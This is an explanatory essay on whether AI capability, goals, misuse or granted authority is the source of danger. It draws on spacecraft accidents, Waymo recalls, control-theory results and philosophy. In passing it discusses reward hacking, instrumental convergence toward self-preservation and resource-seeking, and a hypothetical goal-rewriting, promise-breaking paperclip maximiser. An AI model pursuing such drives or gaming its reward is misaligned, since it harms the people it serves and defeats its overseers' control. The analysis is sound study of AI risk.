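# Is capability itself dangerous? Knowledge, goals and reliability in AI systems

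## What the dispute is about

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm. Much of the writing in the field treats the growing ability of these systems as the main thing to fear, because a system that knows more chemistry, plans further ahead or writes better software can also do more damage. By contrast, when a machine fails because it had wrong information about its surroundings, engineers in older fields usually give it better information and expect it to fail less. The dispute is over whether capability is itself dangerous, or whether the danger comes from a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its designers meant it to pursue, from people who use it to do harm, or from the power that people hand over to it.

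A spacecraft from the 1990s illustrates the question more plainly than a modern AI system does, because investigators could trace its program step by step.

### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It stopped transmitting, as planned, when it turned to enter the atmosphere, but it never resumed. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traces the probable cause to a spurious signal lasting a few milliseconds. Because the lander sent no data during its descent, the board could not exclude other causes, though it had "little doubt" about this one.

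The descent engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. Each of the three legs therefore carried a magnetic sensor that signalled when the foot met the ground. The flight software read every sensor once every 10 milliseconds and counted two "on" readings in a row as a landing. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. In JPL's tests, the jolt of unfolding typically set off a sensor for 5 to 33 milliseconds, and any pulse of 20 milliseconds or more was bound to produce two readings in a row. The software then stored "true" for that leg and never cleared it. At 40 metres, a radar reading enabled engine shutdown. The software first checked for sensors stuck on and found none, because the jolt was over. Then it acted on the stored value and cut the engines. Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science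 Committee*, put the impact speed at about 22 metres a second, against a planned 2.4.

One more line of code to reset the stored value to "false" would have prevented this. An engineer testing the next lander found the fault by accident. He pressed the simulated touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines shut down before the landing.

Experts disagree about whether the software malfunctioned. Casani, who chaired the review board, told Congress that the software was "not properly implemented". Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, holds that the legs and the software both performed as their requirements demanded. The systems engineers, who were responsible for the whole spacecraft, had written that the software must not use the sensor data until 12 metres above the surface, a figure they later changed to 40. The project left that sentence out when it turned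 their requirements into a specification for the programmers, so the code met the specification but violated the original requirement. The fault was in the specification if the code is judged by what the programmers were given, and in execution if it is judged by what the systems engineers wrote. The systems engineers' requirement was itself incomplete, because it never mentioned the false signals it was meant to block.

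Leveson draws a broader distinction from the case, between reliability and safety. *Reliability* is the probability that a system does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm. A chemical plant that consistently makes its product while leaking poison into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. An operator who ignores a procedure that is wrong for the circumstances is unreliable, but may prevent an accident. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes the same pattern in most of the five spacecraft losses it covers, where the components met their specifications but the combination still failed. She chose those five because software played some part in them, so they are good evidence that reliable parts can make an unsafe whole but poor evidence of how often this happens.

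### Would more knowledge have saved it?

Missing knowledge was partly to blame, but people on the project already had the missing fact. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the touchdown code without considering that signal, and the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running. This test might well have exposed the fault if the sensors had been wired correctly. The technicians fixed the wiring but did not repeat the test. In late 1999, after NASA lost a sister craft, a team of more than 50 senior specialists listed the ways the landing could fail. The list included a premature touchdown signal, but the contractor's description of the software satisfied the team.

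The lander's computer also had data that contradicted the false signal. Its radar had just measured an altitude of 40 metres when the program acted on a signal that meant it was on the ground, but the program never compared the two. Better sensing would not have helped, because the sensors registered a real jolt, and more frequent readings could have made things worse. If the software had read the sensors every 5 milliseconds under the same two-readings rule, any pulse of 10 milliseconds would have been enough to cut the engines. Experience also contributed to the failure. Engineers had learned from earlier missions that sudden changes in processor load caused trouble, so they had the software start reading the sensors long before it needed them, which let the false signal in.

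So the useful knowledge lay in connecting the behaviour of the legs and the purpose of the shutdown to the line of code that made the decision. Other accidents call for simpler knowledge. O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, a textbook section, describes an airliner that landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm in September 1993. For nine seconds the braking system treated the plane as still airborne, and a safety feature blocked reverse thrust for the same reason. The plane ran off the runway and caught fire, and the inquiry found that the braking software had worked to its specification. Correctly detecting one fact, that the plane was on the ground, would probably have been enough to prevent the accident.

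### Terms

Neither machine pursued a goal in the sense that worries writers on AI. Programmers wrote their behaviour line by line, whereas developers of modern AI systems mostly train them on examples and rewards, then find out afterwards how they behave. Describing these systems requires a few more terms.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system can bring about when it tries, including what it knows and how well it plans | A locksmith can open most doors in the street, whether or not he ever does so uninvited |
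| Goal | The outcome towards which a system's behaviour in fact works, whatever its designers wrote down | A pupil who crams and forgets is working towards a pass mark, whatever the syllabus is for |
| Specification | The designers' statement of what the system should do: a rule, a reward, a set of examples or a text | A shopping list |
| Alignment | The match between what a system pursues and what its designers intend | A taxi driver who wants the quickest route, as the passenger does |
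| Misuse | Harm that a person does through a system that follows orders | A getaway car that starts first time |
| Agency | A system's disposition to choose and carry out actions over time towards a goal | A chauffeur has it and a road map does not |
| Authority | The permissions, tools and freedom from supervision that people give a system | The house keys and bank card that a family gives a carer |

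A "goal" in this sense does not require a mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) likewise say that the systems they discuss need not be conscious or have humanlike desires to be dangerous.

The lander's two kinds of error have rough counterparts in training. Designers may reward the wrong thing, such as points in a racing game when they wanted the system to win the race. A system that then scores well in a way that defeats their purpose is *reward hacking*. Bales and colleagues call the designers' mistake reward misspecification. Correcting the reward fixes that mistake, but the system may still learn a goal that fits the reward only in the situations that training covered, which they call goal misgeneralization.

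### Counting expected harm

A simple product helps to keep the arguments apart:

expected harm = number of occasions × chance of a harmful attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × size of the harm

An "attempt" here means any action, intended to harm or not, that would do harm if it went through, such as cutting the engines at 40 metres.

Suppose that an AI assistant handles a million requests a year. One request in 100,000 leads to a harmful attempt, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs $50,000 on average. That makes ten attempts, one success and an expected loss of $50,000 a year. If a more capable version succeeds half the time and each success costs $200,000, the expected loss is 10 × 0.5 × $200,000, or $1 million. This is twenty times the original loss, although the system is no more inclined to do harm. To keep the expected loss at $50,000, the chance that a request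 leads to a harmful attempt would have to fall to one in two million, or to one in 20 million if the more capable version also attracts ten times as many requests.

More capability therefore lowers expected harm only when it reduces the chance of a harmful attempt by a larger factor than it raises the other three combined. It affects each of them differently.

Knowledge can do the most good by reducing the chance of a harmful attempt. If a system makes harmful attempts out of ignorance, as the braking system did at Warsaw, better information reduces them. If the attempts come from its goals, information alone may not reduce them, and may increase them by making new methods available. In cases of misuse, the attempts start with the user, and their number depends on what people want and whether the system refuses.

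Capability usually raises the chance of success and the size of the harm. Authority limits both, because an assistant with no access to a bank account cannot simply empty it, though a system good enough at breaking into computers may not need anyone to give it access. But a competent system may also catch its own mistake early and keep the damage small. Leveson gives an engineering example in which the likelihood and severity of harm move in opposite directions. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but may do more damage when it does, because the pressure at that moment is higher.

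People decide how often an AI system is used, and they tend to give more work to systems that do it well. Software is also easy to copy. Bales and colleagues think people might hand over considerable power to AI systems because they perform well, for example when armed forces let them control drones.

Expected value is a limited measure of risk. A thousand small losses and one catastrophe can have the same expected value, but few people would be indifferent between them. Copies of one system share its flaws, so they may fail at the same time. The worst problem is that the probability of an attempt is often unknown. Before the landing, the specialists who reviewed the lander were not concerned about a premature shutdown. Afterwards, based on new tests, Casani said it was almost certain that at least one leg had produced a false signal long enough to count.

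### Three senses of "source of danger"

Someone who calls capability the source of the danger may mean that there would be no harm without it (a necessary condition), or that it is enough to cause harm by itself (a sufficient condition). A more practical meaning is that changing capability would reduce expected harm more than changing any other factor would, for the same effort or sacrifice.

The lander shows that a necessary condition of a failure may be neither sufficient for it nor a good thing to change. The crash, as the board reconstructed it, required the lander's ability to cut its own engines, but so did every successful landing. The best fix was to change one line of code rather than remove that ability, because a lander whose engines keep firing after touchdown may topple.

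Because the formula multiplies its factors, harm is zero when any factor is zero. Capability is therefore necessary for harm, but saying so is not very informative, because harmful attempts and occasions for them are necessary too. Hardly anyone claims that capability alone is sufficient, though one well-known argument comes close. According to the *instrumental convergence* thesis, very different goals give a capable agent similar sub-goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. If that holds, a very capable agent could be dangerous with almost any goal. But in Bales and colleagues' account, catastrophe also requires that people build and deploy the system, that it obtain power, and that its power lead to disaster. They also think AI systems might obtain power without superhuman ability, either through great numbers of copies or because people give it to them.

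The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If true, it means that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but it leaves open how often capable systems will have bad ones. It therefore does not prove that intelligence is dangerous, though it is often cited as proof.

Some disagreements disappear once it is clear that the two sides mean different things. An official who wants to keep knowledge of pathogens out of AI models is pointing out that one kind of attack requires that knowledge. A researcher who answers that goals are the real problem may mean that work on goals would do the most good over the next year. Both can be right. Other disagreements remain because they are about facts. They concern whether, and by how much, harmful attempts become rarer as systems learn more, and what it would take to change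 each factor.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI models already obliges companies to examine sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities, including its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (roughly, what its surroundings let it do). This is close to the division between capability, goals and authority, but "propensity" is broader than "goal". It includes, for example, a model's tendency to hallucinate, that is, to produce false statements as if they were facts. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a government-backed survey of the evidence, instead divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the same survey, reports the scientists' view that large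 gains in performance amplify potential risks. That view is consistent with the formula on the chance of success and the size of the harm, but "potential" leaves open the chance of an attempt, which is what most of the argument is about.

### The four positions

- *Knowledge makes a system reliable.* Systems do harm mostly because they lack a fact or misread a situation, so the more they know, the fewer harmful attempts they make.
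- *The danger lies in the goals.* A system that pursues something other than what its designers meant is the real hazard, and capability matters because it makes such a system more likely to succeed.
- *Knowledge is dangerous whoever holds it.* Some knowledge, such as how to make a disease spread more easily, lets one ill-intentioned person do enormous harm, so a system that can pass it on is hazardous even if its own goals are sound.
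- *The danger lies in agency and authority.* Harm comes when people let a system act for itself with wide permissions and little supervision, a view with roots in system-safety engineering, so that the same knowledge may be safe in an adviser and unsafe in an operator whom nobody checks.

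## The view that knowledge makes a system reliable

People who hold that knowledge makes a system reliable think most machine failures resemble the Warsaw accident, where the braking system lacked one fact. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made this case to a general audience in *The Master Algorithm* (2015). He argued that computers already make many decisions, such as who gets credit, and often make them badly because they have so little information. An online shop, for example, recommends more watches to someone who has just bought one. He wrote that people worry about computers becoming too clever and taking over the world, but the real problem is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world".

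In terms of expected harm, his point is that there are already so many occasions that even a small fall in the chance of a harmful attempt prevents a lot of harm. Suppose lenders' programs assess ten million applications a year and wrongly reject 2% of them. Better data that halved the error rate would prevent 100,000 wrongful rejections a year.

Examples like these show only that ignorance causes some failures. A stronger claim is that no system can be reliable without knowledge. This claim has mathematical support from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, which flourished in the mid-twentieth century.

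### Requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treats control as a game. A disturbance arrives, a *regulator* (a thermostat, say, or a pilot) gives a response, and the two together determine the outcome. The regulator's job is to keep the outcome within an acceptable set whatever arrives. Here is a game with eight disturbances and two responses, in which each response sends different disturbances to different outcomes:

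| Disturbance | Outcome of response A | Outcome of response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | e |
| 2 | b | f |
| 3 | c | g |
| 4 | d | h |
| 5 | e | a |
| 6 | f | b |
| 7 | g | c |
| 8 | h | d |

If a regulator always gives response A, all eight outcomes can occur. If it gives A to disturbances 1 to 4 and B to the rest, only a, b, c and d can occur. Four is the minimum because each outcome appears just once in each column, so no outcome can result from more than two of the eight disturbances. With r disturbances and c responses, the minimum number of outcomes is r/c. This is the *law of requisite variety*, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities.

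This regulator's success depends on which of the four outcomes are acceptable. If a, b, c and d are all harmless, it never fails. If only a is acceptable, it succeeds against two of the eight disturbances, and it would need at least eight responses to succeed every time. Ashby gives the example of a press photographer who has to shoot twenty subjects that differ in distance and light. The camera needs at least twenty settings to give every negative the same sharpness and density.

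So far this is a law about the range of available actions. Its connection with knowledge is clearer in terms of *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 3 bits, and four equally likely outcomes have 2. Write H(D), H(R) and H(E) for the entropies of the disturbance, the response and the outcome, and H(R|D) for the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who knows the disturbance. The law then becomes:

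H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

The formula follows from combining three relations. The joint uncertainty of the disturbance and the response is the same whichever is counted first, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R). For any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, so the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance once the response is known, and H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). Knowing the response cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain, so H(E) ≥ H(E|R).

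The difference H(R) − H(R|D) is the amount of information that the response carries about the disturbance. In the table it is 1 bit, which leaves at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits of uncertainty in the outcome. If a regulator chose at random among a thousand responses, its choice would carry no information about the disturbance, and the bound would not fall at all. Reducing the uncertainty therefore requires knowledge as well as the power to act. Ashby concludes that a regulator can do no better than its capacity as a channel of communication. The touchdown code on the Mars Polar Lander lacked this knowledge. The jolt of the unfolding legs and a real landing both left it with the same stored value, so it gave both the same response.

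Critics doubt that the law applies much to the real world. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who take it for an empirical truth may miss other ways to control things. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. Ashby would have conceded much of this. He wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment, because it is a theorem about how one can fill in a table. He also extended it to cases where the surroundings absorb some of the disturbance on their own, as a tortoise's shell does, so the regulator needs correspondingly less information. The law limits a regulator only where differences between situations affect the outcome and nothing else evens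 them out. This is true of an aircraft's brakes, which should be applied on the runway but not in the air.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) measured a regulator's success by low entropy in the outcomes. According to their theorem, the simplest of the most successful regulators gives exactly one response to each state of the system it controls. They call it a model of the system in the sense that its responses are a function of the system's states.

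The proof has two steps. First, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome x and sometimes one that leads to outcome y. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower their entropy. If x and y were the only outcomes, for example, moving from a 60:40 split to 70:30 would cut the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. So a regulator already at minimum entropy cannot be mixing outcomes in any state. Second, it may still alternate between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this doesn't lower the entropy, and the simplest such regulator always gives the same response in a given state.

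The assumptions are strong. The frequencies of the system's states must stay the same or change only slowly, and state and response together must determine the outcome. The regulator must also respond to the actual state, which rules out poor sensors. Low entropy means only that outcomes are predictable, so a broken boiler that leaves the house at 5 degrees all winter counts as a perfect regulator. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that a needlessly complicated regulator might do just as well without being a model.

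Conant and Ashby's paper had more than 1,700 citations by late 2024, according to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but readers dispute whether it proves the claim in its title. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thinks it does not. Under Conant and Ashby's definition, a regulator that just copies its input to its output counts as a model, however complex the system is. Even with that repaired, he argues, the proof shows only that the best regulator behaves *as if* it first worked out the state of the system and then chose a response, which it need not do internally.

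Wentworth's repair adds a reason to store information. Consider a night nurse who writes a handover note. The nurse has watched the patient for hours, the note has to be short, and the day doctor may face any of several decisions that the nurse cannot foresee. Wentworth proves that, under four conditions, the note must be equivalent to a complete set of probabilities for the patient's possible states, given everything the nurse observed:

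- The decisions must be the best possible on the evidence.
- The evidence must arrive in stages.
- The note must hold as little as possible without making any decision worse.
- The later decisions must be varied enough that any difference in the probabilities would change at least one of them.

The shortest adequate note will distinguish between two nights of observations only if they support different probabilities, since otherwise they call for the same decisions. If the probabilities differ, the note has to distinguish between the nights, because they call for different decisions in at least one case the doctor might face. A neural network is roughly like such a note, since training compresses a lot of data into a limited set of numbers before anyone knows what users will ask. The likeness is only rough because training seldom produces the best possible decisions.

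The word "model" is still ambiguous. Researchers in artificial life, who build simple lifelike machines and simulations, have made many systems that do their tasks with no visible model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer can nonetheless interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its surroundings. This preserves the slogan, but the model may then exist only in the observer's interpretation.

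*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Francis and Wonham, 1976) gives a narrower result with a more concrete model. It covers linear systems, where effects are proportional to causes. To bring a persistent error all the way to zero, and keep doing so when the machine's properties change slightly, a feedback controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. Suppose a cruise control adds 5 units of thrust for every kilometre per hour below the set speed. On a long hill that requires 10 extra units, the car settles at 2 km/h too slow, because without an error there would be no extra thrust. Engineers fix this with a component that adds up the error over time until the error disappears. The component then holds its value, which makes it a very small model of a constant slope. A headwind that rose and fell in a steady rhythm would require an oscillator with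 the same rhythm.

Such a controller still has to lose some speed before it reacts. Conant and Ashby consider this kind of regulation inferior to regulation that responds to causes, and they illustrate the difference with a cow. When cold air blows past the cow, its skin senses the cold and its body temperature rises before its blood has cooled. Knowing the causes is far more useful than correcting errors quickly when a system's first error may be a crash.

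*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a theorem that, unlike these, covers agents that are merely good. Suppose an agent must bet on whether a given result will follow at most k times or more than k times if it repeats some action 10,000 times in the same situation. If the true chance of that result is 30% each time, a good agent will switch its bet when k is near 3,000. An observer can work out the agent's estimate of how the world works from the value of k at which it switches.

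Nayebi measures performance by *regret*, the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. If regret averages 1% over all such bets, his bound implies that the estimates are off by at most about three percentage points on average. The proof assumes a world with a finite number of fully visible states and unchanging rules. When the agent sees only part of the world, Nayebi proves only that it must remember enough to tell apart histories that call for different bets. If each bet covers a single attempt, the agent can do well without an accurate model.

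Together these results make a good case that broad competence requires knowledge, but they do not show that knowledge is sufficient for it. A system that lacks the relevant information is bound to fail somewhere, but one that has it may fail too, as the lander did even though its radar gave an altitude of 40 metres. Accident records are needed to determine how much extra competence helps in practice.

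### Evidence from driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over that distance. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less common. At intersections, where a driver has to predict what several other people will do, the cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had about 404. The improvement was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, where the cars had 88 and human drivers would have had 169, but those include cases in which another driver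 runs into the back of a Waymo.

The human figure comes from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same areas. Waymo's analysts excluded freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They also raised the human injury rate, because the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that the regulator requires and that outsiders can check.

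This is strong evidence that a competent machine can prevent accidents, but weaker evidence that its knowledge is the reason, because a driverless car also does not drink, get tired or look at its phone, and it is being compared with the average driver rather than an alert one. A better test would follow the same cars before and after they learned to recognise something new. Waymo's troubles on freeways are closer to such a test.

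In April and May 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones. The company recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June because the software had failed to recognise the closures, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. But on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" after they had repeatedly entered work zones. A video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break had also spread widely, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company then halted freeway rides across the country, its second freeway halt of the year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026)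 in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

Waymo issued two more recalls that month, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy for that problem and knew of no collisions or injuries from it. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car obeyed the officer's signals until something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the software for that fault. Nayebi's result on memory would predict this kind of failure, since the right action depended on something the car had seen a moment earlier.

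These incidents all appear to support the view that the danger comes from ignorance. Nothing suggests that the cars had any goal other than reaching the passenger's destination, and the obvious remedy in each case is to make them better at recognising cones, signs and hand signals. But that may be hard to do. NHTSA is also investigating whether a software update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo cars from passing school buses whose red lights were flashing. Most of the violations came after the update.

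The freeway incidents are consistent with the 82% figure, because the human benchmark covers only surface streets. They do show that the same car can be much less competent on one kind of road than on another. Waymo's success in cities gave it a reason to offer freeway rides, so a system can become more reliable at each task while its owner moves it on to tasks it handles less well.

### Where the target comes from

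The case for knowledge is strongest when everyone agrees on what the system should achieve. Nobody disputes that a taxi should stay out of a work zone, or that a plane should brake on the runway. Domingos's examples are similar, since the shop and the customer would both prefer a better recommendation. The case may also apply to errors in large AI models, to the extent that those errors are incoherent and don't come from a consistent wrong aim.

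Every theorem above takes the goal as given. Ashby assumes throughout his book that "outside considerations" have already settled the goal, and studies only how to reach it. Conant and Ashby replace the goal with low entropy, which the broken boiler satisfies. Wentworth's regulator maximises whatever measure of value someone supplies, and Nayebi's agent wins whatever bets it faces.

In the table of eight disturbances, suppose that outcomes a, b, c and d are safe and e, f, g and h are disasters. A regulator that can tell disturbances 1 to 4 from 5 to 8 can secure a safe outcome every time by giving response A to the first four and B to the others. A regulator with the opposite target needs the same single bit of information, and can secure a disaster every time by swapping the two responses. Without that information, a regulator that always gave response A would cause a disaster half the time,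 if the disturbances were equally likely. Knowledge therefore lowers the disaster rate from 50% to zero when the target is right, and raises it to 100% when the target is wrong.

Even if a clever system would understand what its makers meant, as one reply holds, in these theorems that understanding would add one more fact to the system's model without changing its target.

Ashby imagined a controller, C, who chooses the target that the regulator must pursue. He showed that if the regulator is perfect, C has complete control over the outcome, whatever disturbances arise. With a thermostat, C is the person who turns the dial. With a trained AI system, the goal that training happened to produce takes C's place, and it may differ from the one the designers intended.

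## The view that the danger lies in the goals

People who think the danger lies in the goals hold that ability serves a bad aim as well as a good one, so the danger depends on who or what sets the aim. In Ashby's engineering version of this idea, a controller C can turn a perfect regulator to any end. Philosophers were arguing about the idea more than two thousand years earlier.

### The doctor who can also poison

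In Plato's *Hippias Minor* (1926 translation), Socrates questions Hippias, a travelling teacher who believes that truthful people and liars are opposites. Socrates gives the example of three times seven hundred. Someone who knows the answer is 2,100 can give a wrong answer every time if he wants to, while someone bad at arithmetic who tries to lie may give the right answer by accident. The person best at arithmetic is therefore also the most dependable liar about it, and Socrates says the same is true of geometry and astronomy.

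Socrates then argues that a runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who cannot help it, and that a doctor who harms patients on purpose knows more medicine than one who harms them by mistake. If justice is also a kind of power or knowledge, the person who does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", must be the good man. Hippias cannot accept this, and Socrates admits that he can't either. Scholars often read that "if" as a hint at a belief Socrates defends in other dialogues, that nobody does wrong knowingly. On that view, enough knowledge would make a person good.

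In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle called the proof misleading. He wrote that the ability to deceive does not make someone a liar, because a liar is ready to deceive and fond of doing it. He traced the difference to the fact that knowledge can produce opposite effects. Heat can only heat, but medicine can produce both health and disease, because whoever understands health also understands its absence. A doctor who knows which dose of a drug steadies the heart has a good idea which dose would stop it. If knowledge produced its effects automatically, the doctor would have to cure and sicken the patient at the same time, which is impossible. Something else must therefore decide which effect occurs, and Aristotle called it "desire or will".

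This argument shows that knowledge alone does not determine what a person does. It leaves open whether desire is independent of knowledge, since studying medicine might change what the doctor wants. Aristotle also did not treat the two uses as equals, because he thought that medicine deals with health by its own nature and with disease only secondarily.

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant wrote that nothing is good without qualification except a good will. Intelligence, judgement and self-control are usually desirable, but they can become extremely bad when the will that uses them is not good. His example is "the coolness of a villain", which makes the villain far more dangerous. The example also counts against the idea that ability is harmless in itself, because the villain's coolness adds to the danger posed by his bad will.

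Ability is neutral, then, only in the way that a multiplier is neutral. Suppose each unit of ability brings a benefit of 1 if a system's goal is good and a loss of 100 if it is bad, and the chance of a bad goal is p. The expected value of a system with ability A is:

A × [(1 − p) − 100p]

The bracket is positive only if p is below 1/101, or about 1%. Doubling the ability doubles an expected gain if p is 0.5%, but doubles an expected loss if p is 2%. This assumes that benefits and losses both grow in proportion to ability, and that ability has no effect on p. Socrates' belief amounts to denying the second assumption.

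### The purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, applied the idea to machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He was struck by checkers programs that learned from past games and could outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours, and he expected learning machines to be both effective and dangerous. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the game's rules did not match what the country wanted. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, where a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

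Wiener's best-known warning is that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it". He limited this warning to machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to intervene in time. He compared their operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they can't sense the position of their bodies. An owner could survive a badly programmed bottle factory by reading the stock figures every evening. In Wiener's account, the harm comes from a wrong purpose together with a machine that acts before its supervisors can intervene, and acting that fast is a matter of capability.

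He also doubted that a machine could be both fully capable and fully obedient. He wrote that slaveholders want slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". This worry would remain even if the designers gave the machine the right purpose.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the difficulty of stating a purpose the *King Midas problem*. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He got exactly what he asked for, his food and relatives included, and died miserable and alone. Russell concludes that designers should not give a machine a fixed objective, because any objective they write down will leave out something they care about, and a machine that treats it as complete has no reason to protect what is missing. He would rather have machines that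 remain uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from them.

Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher in Brussels, explains in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) why the omissions are so hard to avoid. Even a shopper choosing an ordinary product weighs price, safety, looks, reliability, environmental impact and much else. A list of 24 criteria would still be incomplete. The shopper would also have to score each product on every criterion and decide whether, say, sustainability counts for three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. People make such choices easily, but mostly by relying on values they are unaware of and so cannot write down.

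Midas's wish was foolish, but it killed him because it worked so well. If the spell had turned only one object a day to gold, he could still have eaten and had time to notice his mistake.

### The orthogonality thesis

Some critics find such stories absurd when the wish-granter is supposed to be very intelligent. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, attacking a proposal by Bill Hibbard, imagined a machine that was meant to make people happy but measured happiness by counting smiles, and so filled the universe with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard and others replied that a machine that confused smiley faces with happiness would hardly be intelligent.

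The usual answer to them is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that, in principle, "more or less any" level of intelligence could go with "more or less any" final goal. A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine might understand that smiley faces are not happiness and still produce smiley faces, because those are what it pursues.

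"In principle" means that a combination is possible, even if it would be hard to build. "More or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple machine cannot pursue a goal too complicated for it to represent, and Bostrom's example is a superintelligent agent whose final goal is to be stupid.

"Can vary freely" is also ambiguous. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two readings:

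- *Strong orthogonality:* in every environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal.
- *Weak orthogonality:* for more or less any such pair, there is at least one environment in which the two are compatible.

The difference is like that between claiming that every plant grows in every soil and claiming that every plant grows in some soil.

Their objection to the strong reading comes from game theory. Suppose a machine that cares only about paperclips would gain 100 of them from Alice's help, and promises her a reward that would use up 10. Once she has helped, it would have 90 paperclips if it kept the promise and 100 if it broke it. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the machine gets nothing. Now suppose the machine visibly rewrites its goal so that a broken promise counts as a loss of 20 paperclips. Breaking the promise is then worth only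 80 to it, so Alice can trust it and helps, and it ends up with 90. A more intelligent machine is more likely to see this advantage, so the goal it ends up with depends partly on its intelligence.

This works only if the machine needs other agents and they can see at least part of its goal. Miller and colleagues expect a machine among many equally matched rivals to give up almost its entire original goal for one that helps it survive. But they accept that the thesis applies in full when one machine is far more powerful than everyone else. Their examples therefore refute the strong reading but not the weak one. This is not very reassuring, because people who fear superintelligent AI mostly fear a machine that no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

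### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a more basic objection in 2021. They summarised the standard argument for catastrophic risk in two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. In the first it means *general* intelligence, the ability to outperform people in virtually every domain of interest. In the second it means *instrumental* intelligence, or skill in achieving whatever goals one has. Since ethics is a domain of interest, a machine that outperformed people in every domain would also be better at moral reasoning, and could see that making paperclips does not justify killing people.

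Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine that plays the board game Go. Writers on AI risk readily suppose that it would consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or killing everyone to improve its chances, but never that it might think killing everyone is bad. Müller and Cannon consider this limit on its thinking arbitrary.

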